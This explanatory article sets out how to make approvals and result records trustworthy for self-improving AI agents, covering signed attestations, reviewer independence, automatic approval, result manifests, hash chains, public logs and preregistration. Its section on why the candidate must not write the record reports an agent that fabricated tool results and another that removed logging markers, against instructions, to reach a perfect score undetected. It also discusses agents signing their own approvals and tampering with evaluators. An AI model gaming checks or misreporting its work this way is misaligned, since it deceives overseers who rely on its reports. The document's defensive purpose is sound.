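A standard file format for approvals lets other people check them with existing software. One such format comes from in-toto, an open-source project for securing software supply chains. It is for attestations, which are signed claims about how a piece of software was produced. The attestation framework is still under development. An attestation has three layers. The predicate contains the details of the claim, the statement identifies the type of claim and the item it is about, and the envelope carries the signatures.

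The reviewer's approval of the fourth candidate might look like this in outline:

```
envelope
  payload type     in-toto statement
  payload
    subject        candidate record, sha256 digest D5
    predicate type adoption approval, version 1 (the team's own type)
    predicate      result record D8; approver, role, scope, limit,
                   time, expiry, conditions
  signatures       reviewer's key ID and signature
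```

The payload is the decision record, D9, so the reviewer signs the decision itself. The result record, D8, is in the predicate because a statement applies to each of its subjects. If D8 were a second subject, a program looking for approved items could treat it as approved.

Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches the subject by digest alone and the subject's name is optional, so renaming the candidate neither breaks the approval nor transfers it to another version. But a subject may list digests from several hash functions, and one match is enough. If an approval lists both a SHA-1 and a SHA-256 digest, a file that matches only the SHA-1 digest could pass. The specification lets the people who write and read attestations agree on which functions are acceptable, so the hypothetical team should accept only SHA-256.

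Under in-toto's parsing rules, software must normally ignore fields it doesn't recognise, in statements and in any predicate type that adopts the rule. This lets people add information without breaking older programs. But if the team added an expiry field to an existing approval type, older programs would ignore it and accept expired approvals. A new restriction therefore needs a new predicate type, which older programs will not recognise as an approval.

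The envelope format is DSSE, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope. *DSSE Envelope* (2024) describes it as a JSON object containing the payload in Base64 (a way of writing any bytes as plain text), the payload's type and a list of signatures. The envelope contains the exact bytes that were signed, so nobody has to rebuild them in canonical form. After checking a signature, a program should read the approval from the bytes it checked. If it decodes the envelope again with different software, it may act on different content.

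in-toto also has a predicate type for test results. As in-toto defines it, the type has fields for the overall result, the configuration and a link, and separate lists of the tests that passed, gave warnings or failed. It has no field for repeated trials, so the invented team would have to give each trial its own name and list 87 as passed and 63 as failed. It also lacks fields for an approver, a spending limit or an expiry date.

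The team therefore needs its own type for approvals. It can propose one to in-toto's maintainers, who vet new types, or define one privately. The security company Xygeni lists several standard types in its *attestation format* and adds its own.

### Requiring several signatures

A DSSE envelope can hold several signatures on the same payload. Both Secure Systems Lab's *package dsse*, a library for the format, and in-toto's *Metadata Model* let a program require a minimum number of them. Suppose the invented team has three reviewers and wants two to approve every adoption:

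1. List the three reviewers' public keys and set the threshold to 2.
2. Check each signature in the envelope against the listed keys.
3. Count the different keys that produced a valid signature.
4. Accept the approval only if the count is at least 2.

Two signatures from the same key count only once, but one person who holds two of the keys can meet the threshold alone. The threshold also doesn't distinguish between roles. If the team wants one reviewer and the budget holder to sign, it needs a separate list for each role, each with a threshold of 1. With all four people on one list and a threshold of 2, two reviewers could approve without the budget holder.

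All the signers sign the same bytes. If one reviewer wants an extra condition, the team has to write a new statement and collect every signature again. This is a nuisance, but it prevents two people from believing they approved the same thing when each had different conditions in mind.

### Authority and independence

A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer understood the approval or had the authority to give it. Any employee can create a key and correctly sign an approval for a million-dollar expense. The harness therefore needs a list of who may approve what, and the agent must not be able to edit that list.

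in-toto's original system has such a list, called a layout. According to CNCF TAG Security's *in-toto security self-assessment*, written within the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a layout defines the steps in producing the software and who may carry out each one. The invented team's layout could allow only the budget holder to approve a plan and only a reviewer to approve an adoption. However, in-toto's *in toto spec* does not try to stop an authorised person from introducing a flaw by accident while following every step. It also assumes that no two developers conspire.

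An approver should be independent of the work as well as authorised. Koch distinguishes five levels:

| Level | Who checks the work |
|---|---|
| I0 | The same agent, in the same context |
| I1 | A checker with a fresh context |
| I2 | A separate checker, whose requirements and tests are protected |
| I3 | An authenticated person or system that can't change the work, the policy or the criteria |
| I4 | A qualified person or team that is organisationally independent |

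Asking another model, or the same model with a new prompt, is not enough by itself to reach I3 or I4. The invented team's reviewer is at I3 only if they can't edit the candidate or the pass rule.

Reviewers sometimes want to adopt a candidate that did not meet the rule, such as one that gained 9 passes instead of 10 but fixed an urgent problem. Koch would let an authorised person waive the rule for a limited scope and time, but the record must then show "waived" instead of "pass". Nobody may waive the identity and digest checks.

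There is little evidence yet on how well either design works in practice. Koch's tests show that software can apply the rules to prepared scenarios, but Koch excludes fraudulent decisions by an authorised person. Creadore reports that Praxa passed all 1,027 of its unit tests, but ran them personally and did not publish the detailed transcripts. Attacks that substitute one approval for another are part of a planned study that has not begun.

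### Common failures

The simplest failure is to sign "adopt edit-4" instead of D5, because the approval still appears to cover the folder after the agent changes a file in it. People also make small changes after a review, such as correcting a typo or resolving a conflict with another edit, and may feel that asking for another review would be pedantic. But changing one word in a prompt can alter what the agent does, and neither the review nor the test results cover the new text. The changed version is a new candidate and needs a new approval.

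A reviewer can also sign the correct digest after reading text that doesn't match the content it covers. If the approval screen shows the agent's summary, "clarifies the testing instructions", the reviewer may not see that the patch also removes a time limit. Praxa requires the stored record, the displayed approval and the content that the gate checks to match, and it attaches the approval to the exact action instead of a later paraphrase. For a self-improving agent, the screen should show the file differences that the harness computed.

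Reused approvals are harder to notice because every digest is correct. Suppose the invented team runs its experiment, dislikes the result and starts again under the same plan before Friday. The second run also matches D1 and stays within the $2,100 limit, but the team has now spent up to $4,200 and had a second chance to get a winner by luck. A single-use approval prevents this. If the team resumes a run after a crash, the harness should continue the original trial and dollar counts.

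If five people share one signing key, nobody can tell from the signature who approved the change. A key on the computer where the agent runs commands is worse, because the agent may be able to sign its own approvals. Each approver needs a personal key on a separate device, and the team should remove a key from the trusted list when its owner changes jobs.

No signature format can show whether a reviewer read what they signed. The team can ask reviewers to write down what they checked, but a hurried reviewer can copy the last answer. A better test is to plant a few faulty changes that the harness will never adopt. If the team plants five, a reviewer who misses half of all faults has only a 3% chance of catching them all (0.5 to the power of 5). If a reviewer misses some, the team should probably first ask how many approvals that person has to handle each day.

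### Automatic approval

Some systems replace the reviewer with a rule. In Ganesan's autonomous mode, one agent chooses a research problem and writes the evaluator for it. Normally a human must approve such an evaluator before the system uses it. In this mode, the kernel approves it after three checks:

1. It runs the evaluator on at least four cases with known answers. Valid solutions must get their stated values, and the evaluator must reject invalid ones or score them no higher than the starting solution.
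2. A second agent audits the task. It confirms that the problem is still open and tries to construct invalid solutions that the evaluator would accept.
3. The kernel runs those invalid solutions through the evaluator itself.

If the audit fails, the first agent gets up to three rounds to repair the task. The kernel then records the approval as automatic, along with the checks behind it. Ganesan's safeguards also include a later check, in which an agent that has never seen the evaluator tests the final solution. Because that check happens after the search, it can support the result but not the permission to run.

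The first of three autonomous runs is the best argument for this approach. The agent chose a problem about error-correcting codes and gave 215 codewords as the record to beat. The auditing agent found public codes with up to 223 codewords and rejected the task. Without the audit, the system would have rediscovered a public code and reported it as a new record. A busy human reviewer might not have looked for newer codes, but a program runs the same checks every time. The two rounds of auditing cost $1.90 in total.

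The second run shows what can go wrong. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent wrote the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so worse solutions got higher scores:

| Comparisons | Intended score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 186 (starting solution) | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 180 (record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179 (would beat the record) | 0.636 | 0.364 |

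The evaluator rejected all 23 invalid solutions from the audit, and the kernel approved it. The checks tested which solutions the evaluator accepted, but not whether it ranked better ones higher. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that 0.545 and 0.455 didn't match, but did not work out why. No agent beat the record in that run, so the mistake did no harm. If an agent had found a solution with 179 comparisons, the system would have treated it as worse and never reported it.

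Human approval might not have been safer. Ganesan had made the same mistake on a chip-design task, but noticed it and cancelled the launch before any agent began work. A person may notice a strange number without looking for it, but a fixed set of checks will keep missing the same kind of fault until somebody adds a check for it. Ganesan now proposes a check that tests whether known solutions that are better also get higher scores.

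In the third run, two websites limited the agents' literature searches, so the kernel approved the task based on a single web page. The final report disclosed this. An automatic approval should therefore include the digest of the rule, the version and full output of each check, and a note of any incomplete checks. It should also name the rule as the approver, because an employee's name would suggest a review that never took place.

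Three runs are too few to estimate how often such approvals fail, but they suggest using automatic approval where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. The runs cost a total of $27.42, and their agents worked in sandboxes and could not publish anything, so wrongly permitting a run would have wasted a few dollars. Wrongly permitting a change to be adopted can do much more harm, because later versions inherit the change and their proposers learn from its logs. The invented team therefore has good reason to keep its human reviewer for adoption.

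## Recording what was observed

In the invented example, the result record D8 contains a row for each of the 1,050 trials, the scores calculated from those rows, and the digest of the program that calculated them. The harness fills in the rows as the trials finish, and the team freezes the record after the last trial.

### One row for every planned run

The harness can create all 1,050 rows before the first trial, because the plan and candidate records already settle the tasks, the versions and the number of trials. A trial that crashes or never starts then leaves an unfinished row instead of disappearing. At the end, every row needs one of five end states:

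| End state | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | The evaluator accepted the work | Every test passed |
| Failed | The evaluator rejected the work, or the agent used up a limit in the plan | The agent was still working after 30 minutes |
| Infrastructure error | Something outside the tested version broke | The container didn't start |
| Cancelled | A person or a spending cap stopped the run | The budget ran out |
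| Not applicable | The plan made the run depend on a condition that never arose | In staged testing, a weak candidate did not qualify for the larger test |

If a manifest records only "passed" or "failed" for each trial, readers can't tell whether the candidate or the infrastructure caused a failure. The fourth candidate passed 87 of its 150 trials and failed 63. If 9 of those failures had actually been infrastructure errors, the infrastructure error rate would have been 6%. The plan allows no verdict when that rate is above 5%, so the team would have adopted the candidate based on a void experiment.

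The pass rate also depends on which end states the team includes in the denominator. A version with 80 passes, 60 failures, 6 infrastructure errors and 4 cancelled runs passed 53% of its planned runs but 57% of its finished ones. Either figure may be reasonable, as long as the team states in the plan which one it will use and applies it to every version.

One complete row might look like this:

```
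run             task 17, fourth candidate (D5), trial 2
end state       passed
attempts        2; the first ended in an infrastructure error
version run     digest of the files that the harness loaded
model           name and configuration code from the provider's replies
output          the agent's patch, by digest
trace           all model calls and tool calls, by digest
test log        14 of 14 tests passed, by digest
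time            11 min working, 2 min waiting for the model's server
cost            second attempt $1.90; first attempt unknown
```

The row keeps both attempts, so a reader can check them against the plan's retry policy. It should also distinguish a new attempt by the agent from a second run of the evaluator on the same work. If the evaluator crashes, the team can rerun it on the stored patch without giving the agent another attempt.

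A manifest should have a separate field for the cause of a failure, along with the error message or exit code that supports it. Zhong and colleagues could trace many failures on short browser tasks to agents that repeated themselves without progress or wrote actions that the software couldn't read, but on longer web tasks, their failure labels were too coarse to show how common each cause was.

### Observation, judgement and statistics

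A row mixes things that can go wrong in different ways. The agent's patch is an observation, "passed" is the evaluator's judgement of it, and 58% is a statistic computed from 150 such judgements. The team should store them separately, because each needs a different repair:

| Part | In the invented example | How to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Patches, traces and test logs | Only a new run can replace a lost or damaged one |
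| Judgement | 87 trials marked "passed" | Apply a corrected evaluator to the stored work |
| Statistic | 58%, a gain of 8 points | Recalculate from the stored judgements |

Suppose the evaluator had wrongly recorded one of the fourth candidate's failures as a pass. Correcting that judgement lowers the candidate's count to 86 and its lead over the parent from 12 passes to 11. The patch and its digest don't change, so anyone who doubts the correction can examine the same evidence. If the team had kept only the total, it would have to run the trial again and would get a different patch.

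In *AgentEvolver*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) build this separation into a system that revises its own tools and instructions while it works on a task. (This is not the team behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.) When the agent evaluates a revision, it has to cite tool calls that really took place. The system stores the results of those calls separately from the agent's verdict, so a later reviewer can reject the verdict and still use the observations.

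One of their cases, an astronomy website, shows why the full observation is worth keeping. A test of the site's data source requested entries for 2 to 4 January but received entries for 1 to 3 January. The response had the expected number of entries, so a check of the format and count would accept it. Finding the wrong dates requires comparing the stored request and response.

In another case, involving a browser game, the agent revised a specialist assistant's prompt, but the running assistant didn't contain the change, and the agent had to roll the revision back. The example row therefore includes a digest of the files the harness loaded. If the result record only copied the candidate's name from the plan, it would attribute the test to a version that never ran.

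The system also records each request as the model received it, because a configuration file doesn't show whether the software switched to another model or shortened the input. If the software shortened a tool result, the system stores the original with the excerpt. A reader can then tell whether the agent failed to act on a warning or never received it.

Statistics, charts and search pages are views computed from the stored events. In *AgentEvolver*, a program that builds such a view saves its output before it marks the events as processed. If it crashes between those steps, it processes some events twice, which it can detect. If it marked the events first, a crash would silently drop some of them from the statistics.

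Complete traces can contain passwords and personal data, so the published version may have to differ from the stored one. Zhong and colleagues omit credentials and raw browser sessions from their public release, or replace them with hashes and a note of what they removed. Someone can recover a short password from a plain hash by hashing guesses until one matches, just as they can with a short test answer.

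### Time and cost

When runs share servers, a single duration for each run can mislead, because a candidate that seems slow may only have waited longer for a busy evaluator. Zhong and colleagues therefore separately record the time spent waiting in a queue, getting the model's reply, running the tool and running the evaluator.

A manifest needs a way to record a cost as unknown. If a connection breaks before the provider reports how many tokens a request used, many programs will store a zero, and the failed attempts will look free. *AgentEvolver* records reported, estimated and unknown usage separately. Its software reserves an estimated amount before each request, and if no report arrives, the estimate keeps counting against the budget until somebody finds evidence of the actual usage.

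The cost of an improvement also includes the attempts that led to it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues give a simple formula for the saving after *n* uses of a cheaper tool:

```
saving = n x (old cost per use - new cost per use) - cost of development
```

Their system rewrote a tool that measures brightness in images from a game. On one real image, the median time fell from 1,345.68 to 940.92 milliseconds, a saving of about 0.4 seconds per use. If the rewrite had taken an hour, it would take about 8,900 uses to recover that time. They did not record the full development time, so they do not claim a break-even point.

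The brightness figures come from three calls to each version of the tool, and the researchers publish all six timings. The old version took between 1,295 and 1,379 milliseconds and the new one between 894 and 959, so the ranges don't overlap. The time fell by 30.08% on this workload and by 90.55% on an artificial image. The researchers report the two workloads separately because an average of the percentages wouldn't describe either one.

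### Why the candidate must not write the record

In a side experiment on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues used a score that depended on a log the candidate controlled. When its input grew very long, the agent's model sometimes output a false report of running a tool, including a made-up result. The researchers had the system try to fix this fault. They tested each version on three tasks and scored it from 0 to 2, using markers that the agent's code wrote into the log at each real tool call.

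Over 150 iterations, one version reached 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications to the original agent, without solving the problem. It had removed the markers, against its instructions, so the checking program could no longer detect the false claims.

The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself. They found that agents gamed the score more often when those functions were visible, but gave no figures for the difference. Hiding the functions probably helps, but it didn't stop the agent with the perfect score from gaming a check it couldn't see, because that agent could still edit the code that produced the evidence.

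The evaluator, or a protected part of the harness around it, should therefore write the result record from what it observed itself, as Ganesan's kernel does with tool calls. The candidate may also keep a log, and a mismatch between the two is useful information. If an expected log is missing, the evaluator should report that it could not check the run, because in the experiment missing evidence looked the same as good behaviour.

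The separation is weaker in *AgentEvolver*, where the agent that proposes a revision also chooses the test cases and judges the outcome. This is the lowest of Koch's levels of independence. The software confirms that the cited calls exist, that they used the right version and that every reported case passed, but it can't verify that the cases were fair. *AgentEvolver* states that stronger conclusions would need independent tests.

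### RSIHub's certified record

Wang and colleagues divide each entry in RSIHub's archive according to who may write it. The framework alone writes the certified fields, such as the score and the test conditions. The improvement method may propose notes of its own, and the framework discards any that would overwrite a certified field. One evaluation goes as follows:

1. The framework commits the candidate's files and scores a fresh copy of that commit.
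2. It stores the outcome with a receipt, which contains a hash of the entry.
3. It checks whether enough trials finished to meet the experiment's coverage rule. If not, the entry stays in the archive but the process stops here.
4. The gate decides whether the candidate may become a parent. It can read the score but not change it.
5. The framework adds the permitted notes.

In a strict mode, each entry also includes a contract whose conditions cover the evaluator's files and settings, the contents and order of the task set, the identity of each trial, the software environment, the model, the number of parallel runs and the retry policy. The contract's identifier is the digest of the full list of conditions in canonical form.

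The framework stores the score before the gate runs. If the computer crashes between the two steps, the framework can resume at the gate without repeating the evaluation, which could produce a different score. If the computer crashes during the evaluation, the framework keeps whatever evidence exists and retries only when a person explicitly requests it. Without that rule, a program that restarted after every crash could discard unlucky runs without anyone noticing.

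The researchers tested these protections by causing faults on purpose:

| What they did | Required outcome |
|---|---|
| Stopped the run while the agent was editing | Resume from the certified parent and admit no half-finished candidate |
| Stopped the run during an evaluation | Keep the old attempt and certify one retry |
| Stopped the run after it had written a receipt | Match the receipts without adding a duplicate entry |
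| Tried to modify the evaluator's files | Reject the change before the certified evaluation |
| Wrote outside the mutable surface | Keep those edits out of the candidate |
| Tried to read protected test evidence while editing | Keep planted marker strings out of the editing agent's material |
| Forged an outcome in the archive | Refuse entries without a valid stamp and a forged "best candidate" |

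Each scenario ran 30 times on Terminal-Bench 2 and 30 times on τ³ Banking, a benchmark in which agents answer customers using a body of documents. All 420 trials reached the required outcome. Median times per scenario ranged from 0.23 to 5.15 seconds.

That is good but limited evidence for these seven cases. Each scenario ran 60 times, so a fault that occurred independently in 5% of runs would have had about a 5% chance of never appearing. The researchers also chose the attacks themselves. An agent that searches for weaknesses may try a different attack, and repeating the seven known ones can't show how the framework would respond to it.

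Wang and colleagues state what their guarantees depend on:

- The framework's own services are trustworthy.
- The host computer and its file permissions work as intended.
- Git and the digest calculations are sound.
- Outside services behave as configured.
- The evaluators are valid, meaning that they measure what they should.

The researchers also say that RSIHub does not confine hostile code. Some editable parts of a method, and some code that connects a candidate to the framework, may run directly on the host computer instead of in a task's container. Code that took control of the host could attack the programs that write the certified fields. They recommend separate isolation and independent attestation of the machine for experiments with that risk. Protecting a finished record from later changes is a further problem.

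The protections added almost no time. Stamping an evaluation and updating the archive took a median of 32 milliseconds in the Terminal-Bench campaign and 11 milliseconds in the banking one. All of the framework's own work took about 0.02% of the time for a generation, which is one round of proposing and testing a candidate. The models and tasks took up nearly all the rest.

### Scores for each split

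An overall score can rise while the score on unseen tasks falls. Wang and colleagues divided the 97 banking tasks into 50 training tasks, whose logs guided the edits, 20 gate tasks, which decided which candidates to keep, and 27 sealed tasks, which they used only for the final report. They then applied four improvement methods to MiniSWE, a small coding agent. Converted from percentages into tasks solved, the results were:

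| Version | Training (of 50) | Gate (of 20) | Sealed (of 27) | All (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 12 | 6 | 9 | 27 |
| AHE | 16 | 7 | 5 | 28 |
| Hyperagents | 17 | 8 | 7 | 32 |
| A-Evolve | 12 | 6 | 9 | 27 |
| GEPA | 11 | 11 | 7 | 29 |

Hyperagents, which can also edit parts of its own improvement procedure, had the highest overall score. Its score rose from 27.8% to 33.0%, but the agent solved two fewer sealed tasks than before. All of the net gain came from tasks used to guide the edits or choose the candidate. AHE, adapted from Lin and colleagues' method, solved one more task overall but four fewer sealed tasks.

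The sealed results don't prove that Hyperagents made the agent worse, because the agent attempted each task only once. Repeated runs of the unchanged agent disagreed on 18.9% of the banking tasks, so the results on about five of the 27 sealed tasks could change between two identical runs. But a reader who saw only the 33.0% would think the improvement carried over to new tasks, which the sealed results don't support. With Codex as the starting agent, AHE's improvement did seem to carry over, since the number of sealed tasks solved rose from 3 to 8.

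The manifest should also record the denominator of every score. Wang and colleagues state each split's score as a share of all 97 tasks, so that the three columns add up to the total. On that scale, the sealed score under Hyperagents fell from 9.3% to 7.2%. As a share of the 27 sealed tasks, it fell from 33% to 26%. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who missed the definition would think that the agent failed more than 90% of the sealed tasks.

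A score for each split is still not enough to compare two versions properly. That takes the result for each task. In *AgentEvolver*, the system solved 600 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro when it could revise itself and 578 when it couldn't, or 82.08% against 79.07%. The runs took place on another machine, and the researchers did not have the results for individual tasks, the settings actually used or the full costs. They point out that the totals fix only the difference between tasks gained and tasks lost. Very different results would fit, assuming that both runs used the same 731 tasks:

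| Solved only with self-revision | Solved only without it | Chance of a gap this large, either way, if self-revision had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | Less than one in a million |
| 66 | 44 | About 5% |
| 122 | 100 | About 16% |

The calculation treats each task on which the runs disagree as a coin toss. The evidence for self-revision would be overwhelming in the first row and weak in the last, yet both rows give 600 and 578. Anyone with two columns of passes and failures could find out which row is closest to the truth.

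### Scoring and analysis rules are inputs

The same observations can support different results under different scoring rules. Suppose a reviewer reads the traces in the invented example and finds that in 6 of the fourth candidate's 87 passing trials, the agent had copied the official fix from the project's history. The parent never did this. The team could treat those six trials in several ways:

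```
count them as passes      87 of 150    12 more than the parent    meets the margin
count them as failures    81 of 150     6 more than the parent    misses the margin
leave them out            81 of 144    56% against 50%            no rule in the plan
```

The decision to adopt the candidate now depends on a rule about cheating that nobody wrote down. The plan record should therefore define cheating and specify how to score it, and the result record should mark the affected trials so that readers can recalculate the result under other scoring rules.

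The effect can be far larger than in this example. METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. The highest figure is over 20 times the lowest.

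The statistical analysis can also change the result, even when every verdict stays the same. In March 2026, METR fixed a problem in the statistical model it uses to turn task results into time horizons, which lowered the values for recent AI models by up to 20%. A reader who compared an estimate from before the fix with one from after it could mistake the correction for a difference between AI models.

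The choice of statistic can also make a failure look like a success. In one *AgentEvolver* case, the system designed strategies for trading shares, and the chosen strategy had a simulated return of about 30%. *AgentEvolver* reports that the strategy failed, because the measure the researchers had fixed beforehand compared it with a benchmark and was slightly negative, at about -0.004. In a separate session, a strategy lost 15.71% on held-out data while buying and holding gained 47.72%. The strategy did have smaller temporary losses, and someone who chose the measure afterwards could have presented that as the main finding.

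The result record therefore needs the digests of the analysis program and of the evaluator that produced the verdicts, along with the analysis program's settings. *AgentEvolver* gives separate identities to results from a benchmark's official grader, a repaired version of that grader and a diagnostic test, so that nobody adds them together. If the analysis program differs from the one in the plan, the team should run both on the stored verdicts and publish both results with the reason for the change. In the invented example, running both takes a few seconds because the 1,050 rows are already stored.

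## Protecting the records from later alteration

A rule against editing finished records works only while everyone obeys it. People also use the word "immutable" for stronger arrangements, and each one requires the reader to trust different people:

| What "immutable" means | Example | Whom the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is supposed to edit the record | A shared folder with a rule against changes | Everyone who can write to the folder |
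| The storage refuses edits | A storage service that blocks changes for five years | The service's operator, and anyone who can change its settings |
| Others can detect an edit | A file whose digest outsiders also hold | At least one of those outsiders, and the hash function |

Storage that blocks edits helps protect records from accidental changes and from an agent that gains access to the archive. It protects less against the team that rents it, because the team can open a second account, upload a more flattering set of records and present them as the originals. Copies of the original digests kept outside the team's control would reveal the substitution, but they can't restore deleted files. Locked storage and outside digests therefore work best together.

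### Hash chains

The invented team's six candidate records all cite the plan, but they don't cite each other. Until the result record exists, the team could delete one of them without breaking any citation. A hash chain prevents this by putting all the records in one sequence:

1. The team writes entry 1, which contains the plan's digest, D1. It hashes the entry to get L1.
2. It writes entry 2, which contains the first candidate's digest, D2, and also L1. It hashes this entry to get L2.
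3. It continues in the same way, so that each entry contains the digest of the one before.

```
entry 1    D1 (plan)                       digest L1
entry 2    D2 (first candidate), L1        digest L2
...
entry 8    D8 (result), L7                 digest L8
entry 9    D9 (decision), L8               digest L9
```

Suppose somebody raises the fourth candidate's count in the result record from 87 to 90. The record's digest is then no longer D8. If they put the new digest into entry 8, that entry's own digest changes too and no longer matches the L8 stored in entry 9. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

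However, the team that owns the chain can repair the break. It would recompute entries 8 and 9, which takes less than a second, and ask its reviewer to sign a new decision record, because the old one cites D8. The new chain is as consistent as the old one and differs only in its last digests, so an outsider can detect the change only by comparing the end of the chain with a copy of L9 made before the edit.

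One copy of the 32-byte digest L9 is enough to protect all nine entries. A copy of L5 protects only the first five, so the team could still rewrite or drop the others. The team should therefore send its latest digest to an outsider just before the first trial, just after the last trial, and after the decision.

Git's history is a hash chain, since each commit contains the ID of its parent. A repository's owner can rewrite the history and overwrite the copy on the server, but a colleague who has an older copy can detect the change. Commit dates don't help detect it, because whoever makes a commit can set its date to anything.

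### Public append-only logs

A team can also submit its digests to a transparency log, a public list where entries can be added but never changed. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes how this helps software developers. If an attacker releases a malicious version of a module in the Go programming language, nobody can hide or delete its log entry, and the module's maintainers can get an alert when the entry appears. Someone has to watch the log, though. The invented team's reviewer could watch for entries signed with their own key, since an approval they don't remember would mean that someone had stolen the key.

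The operator keeps the entries in a Merkle tree and publishes its root. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, using sibling digests in the same way as the proof that a task belongs to a set of fixtures. A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown since an earlier root. For a log that has grown from four entries to six, it works like this:

```
old root    hash of (entries 1-2) and (entries 3-4)
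new root    hash of (old root) and (entries 5-6)
```

A reader who kept the old root asks for the combined digest of entries 5 and 6, hashes it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had changed entry 2 in the meantime, the result would not match the new root. Logs of other sizes are checked the same way but need a few more digests.

These proofs don't stop an operator from showing one log to the team and a different one to its critics, each internally consistent. The usual remedy is to have independent witnesses check that each new root extends the last one they saw, then sign it. Readers accept only roots with enough witness signatures.

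Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a public log called Rekor. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* reports that the second version is generally available and the first is in maintenance mode. The new version serves the log as static files, which makes it cheaper to run. *Rekor v2* lists built-in witnessing among the main changes. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that already sends its signatures to the new version by default.

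Sigstore's documentation gives an availability target of 99.5% for the public log, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. If the plan must be in the log before the first trial, the harness should wait for confirmation before it starts. Sigstore's tools can verify signed content offline (Sigstore, *Cosign v3 is now available*), so later readers don't depend on the log in the same way.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a more general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) define it in the standards-track RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. A SCITT service checks a signed statement against its own policy, adds it to a log and returns a receipt. According to an earlier draft, IETF's *SCITT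 Architecture* (2024), the receipt contains an inclusion proof, the service's signature on the state of the log, and metadata for auditors.

IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), the web interface for these services, was still a draft in May 2026 and does not specify what a service must check before it accepts a statement. One service might verify that the signer belongs to the team while another accepts any valid signature, so a reader needs the service's policy as well as the receipt.

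### Trusted timestamps

An inclusion proof gives an entry's place in the log but not necessarily its date. For a date, the team can use a timestamping service:

1. The team sends the service D1, the digest of its plan. The service never sees the plan itself.
2. The service adds the current time and signs the digest and time together.
3. The team stores the signed reply with the plan.
4. A reader hashes the plan, compares the digest with the one in the reply and checks the service's signature.

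If the timestamping service's clock and key are trustworthy, its reply shows that the plan existed by the stated time. It doesn't show that the plan was written before testing began. The team could secretly run all its tests on Sunday, write and timestamp a flattering plan on Monday, and publish the scores on Friday as if the plan had come first.

The team can make this trick expensive by drawing the tasks at random after the timestamp. For example, the plan could list a pool of 500 tasks and a rule for drawing 50 of them, using a random number that an independent service will publish the next day. Secretly testing the whole pool would take 10,500 trials and cost $21,000 at the example's price of $2 each, ten times as much as the real experiment. Testing only part of the pool would be cheaper but would tell the team less about the results on the 50 drawn tasks.

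### Public preregistration

To preregister an experiment, a team deposits its plan in a public registry under its own name before testing starts. The registry holds a dated copy that the team can't change, and anyone can look up which experiments the team has registered.

*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows what a careful team can achieve without a registry. The study simulated groups of 17 agents that moved around a circle after reading a text description of each other's positions. Groups running on a GPT model synchronized when the description was a short numerical summary, but not when it was a histogram. With a Claude model and the stronger of two settings for how far each action moved an agent, the result was the opposite.

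Before collecting each set of data, the researchers fixed the protocol, prompts, model names, seeds, outcome measures and stopping rules with SHA-256 digests, and their software checked the digests when it ran. They did not deposit any of this in a public registry, and they state that the order of events is "documented by our own records rather than externally attested". They also published the times when their software wrote key files, but those times come from the same records.

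There are still good reasons to believe them. One of the criteria they fixed for the Claude experiment required Claude to show the same pattern as GPT, and they reported that it didn't. A team that invented its criteria afterwards would have little reason to include one it had failed. The main GPT result also doesn't depend much on the exact threshold, which was 0.9 on a scale where 1 means perfect alignment. At the stronger setting, final alignment averaged 0.996 with the summaries, and 0.727 and 0.507 with the two kinds of histogram.

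Ezaki and colleagues also account for every recorded request in a later experiment with Claude:

```
accepted responses                  25,920
excluded duplicate responses             5
connection errors                       44
requests with no recorded result         4
total                               25,973
```

The researchers disclose that they changed the rule for reading responses after seeing the format of the first nine, and that they raised the retry limit from three attempts to six for 12 requests. This disclosure is a good model for a result record. But a count taken from the team's own journal omits any experiment the team didn't enter. The researchers also archived their final data publicly, which makes later changes detectable but doesn't prove what happened before the deposit.

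Suppose the invented team ran three experiments with six useless edits each and published only the best one. The chance of a lead of 12 passes or more by luck would rise from about 30% to about 66%. Every digest in the published manifest would still match, because the manifest would be a true record of one experiment. A hash chain or log started only after the team chose which experiment to publish would also omit the other two.

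Readers can catch omitted results only if the team registered its plans with an outside registry before the runs. If the registry lists three experiments and the team publishes one, readers can ask about the other two. If a registered plan requires 1,050 trials and the result record has 900 rows, they can ask about the missing 150. Registration can't reveal a run that no registered plan mentions, so an auditor would need other evidence, such as the model provider's bill. A bill for $6,300 would suggest unreported runs if the one published experiment cost $2,100.

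### Hardware attestation

The methods so far protect a score after somebody has written it down, but they don't show how it came about. Hardware attestation provides evidence that a particular program produced the score from particular inputs. It uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an isolated part of a computer designed so that even the computer's owner can't interfere with the program inside. An attested evaluation goes roughly as follows:

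1. The hardware loads the evaluation program into the enclave and hashes it.
2. The program hashes the model and the test data as it reads them.
3. The program runs the test and produces a score.
4. The hardware signs the digests and the score with a key that is supposed never to leave the chip.
5. A reader checks the signature with the hardware maker's public key and compares the digests with those in the plan record.

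In *LAMINATOR*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built such a system on Intel's SGX hardware. Their accuracy attestation binds the measured accuracy to digests of the model and the test set. Attestation added at most 0.35% to the time of a test and at most 0.32% to the time of a training run. These figures are relative to the same work running inside an enclave without attestation, so they exclude the overhead of the enclave itself. The models were also tiny by current standards, with 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters.

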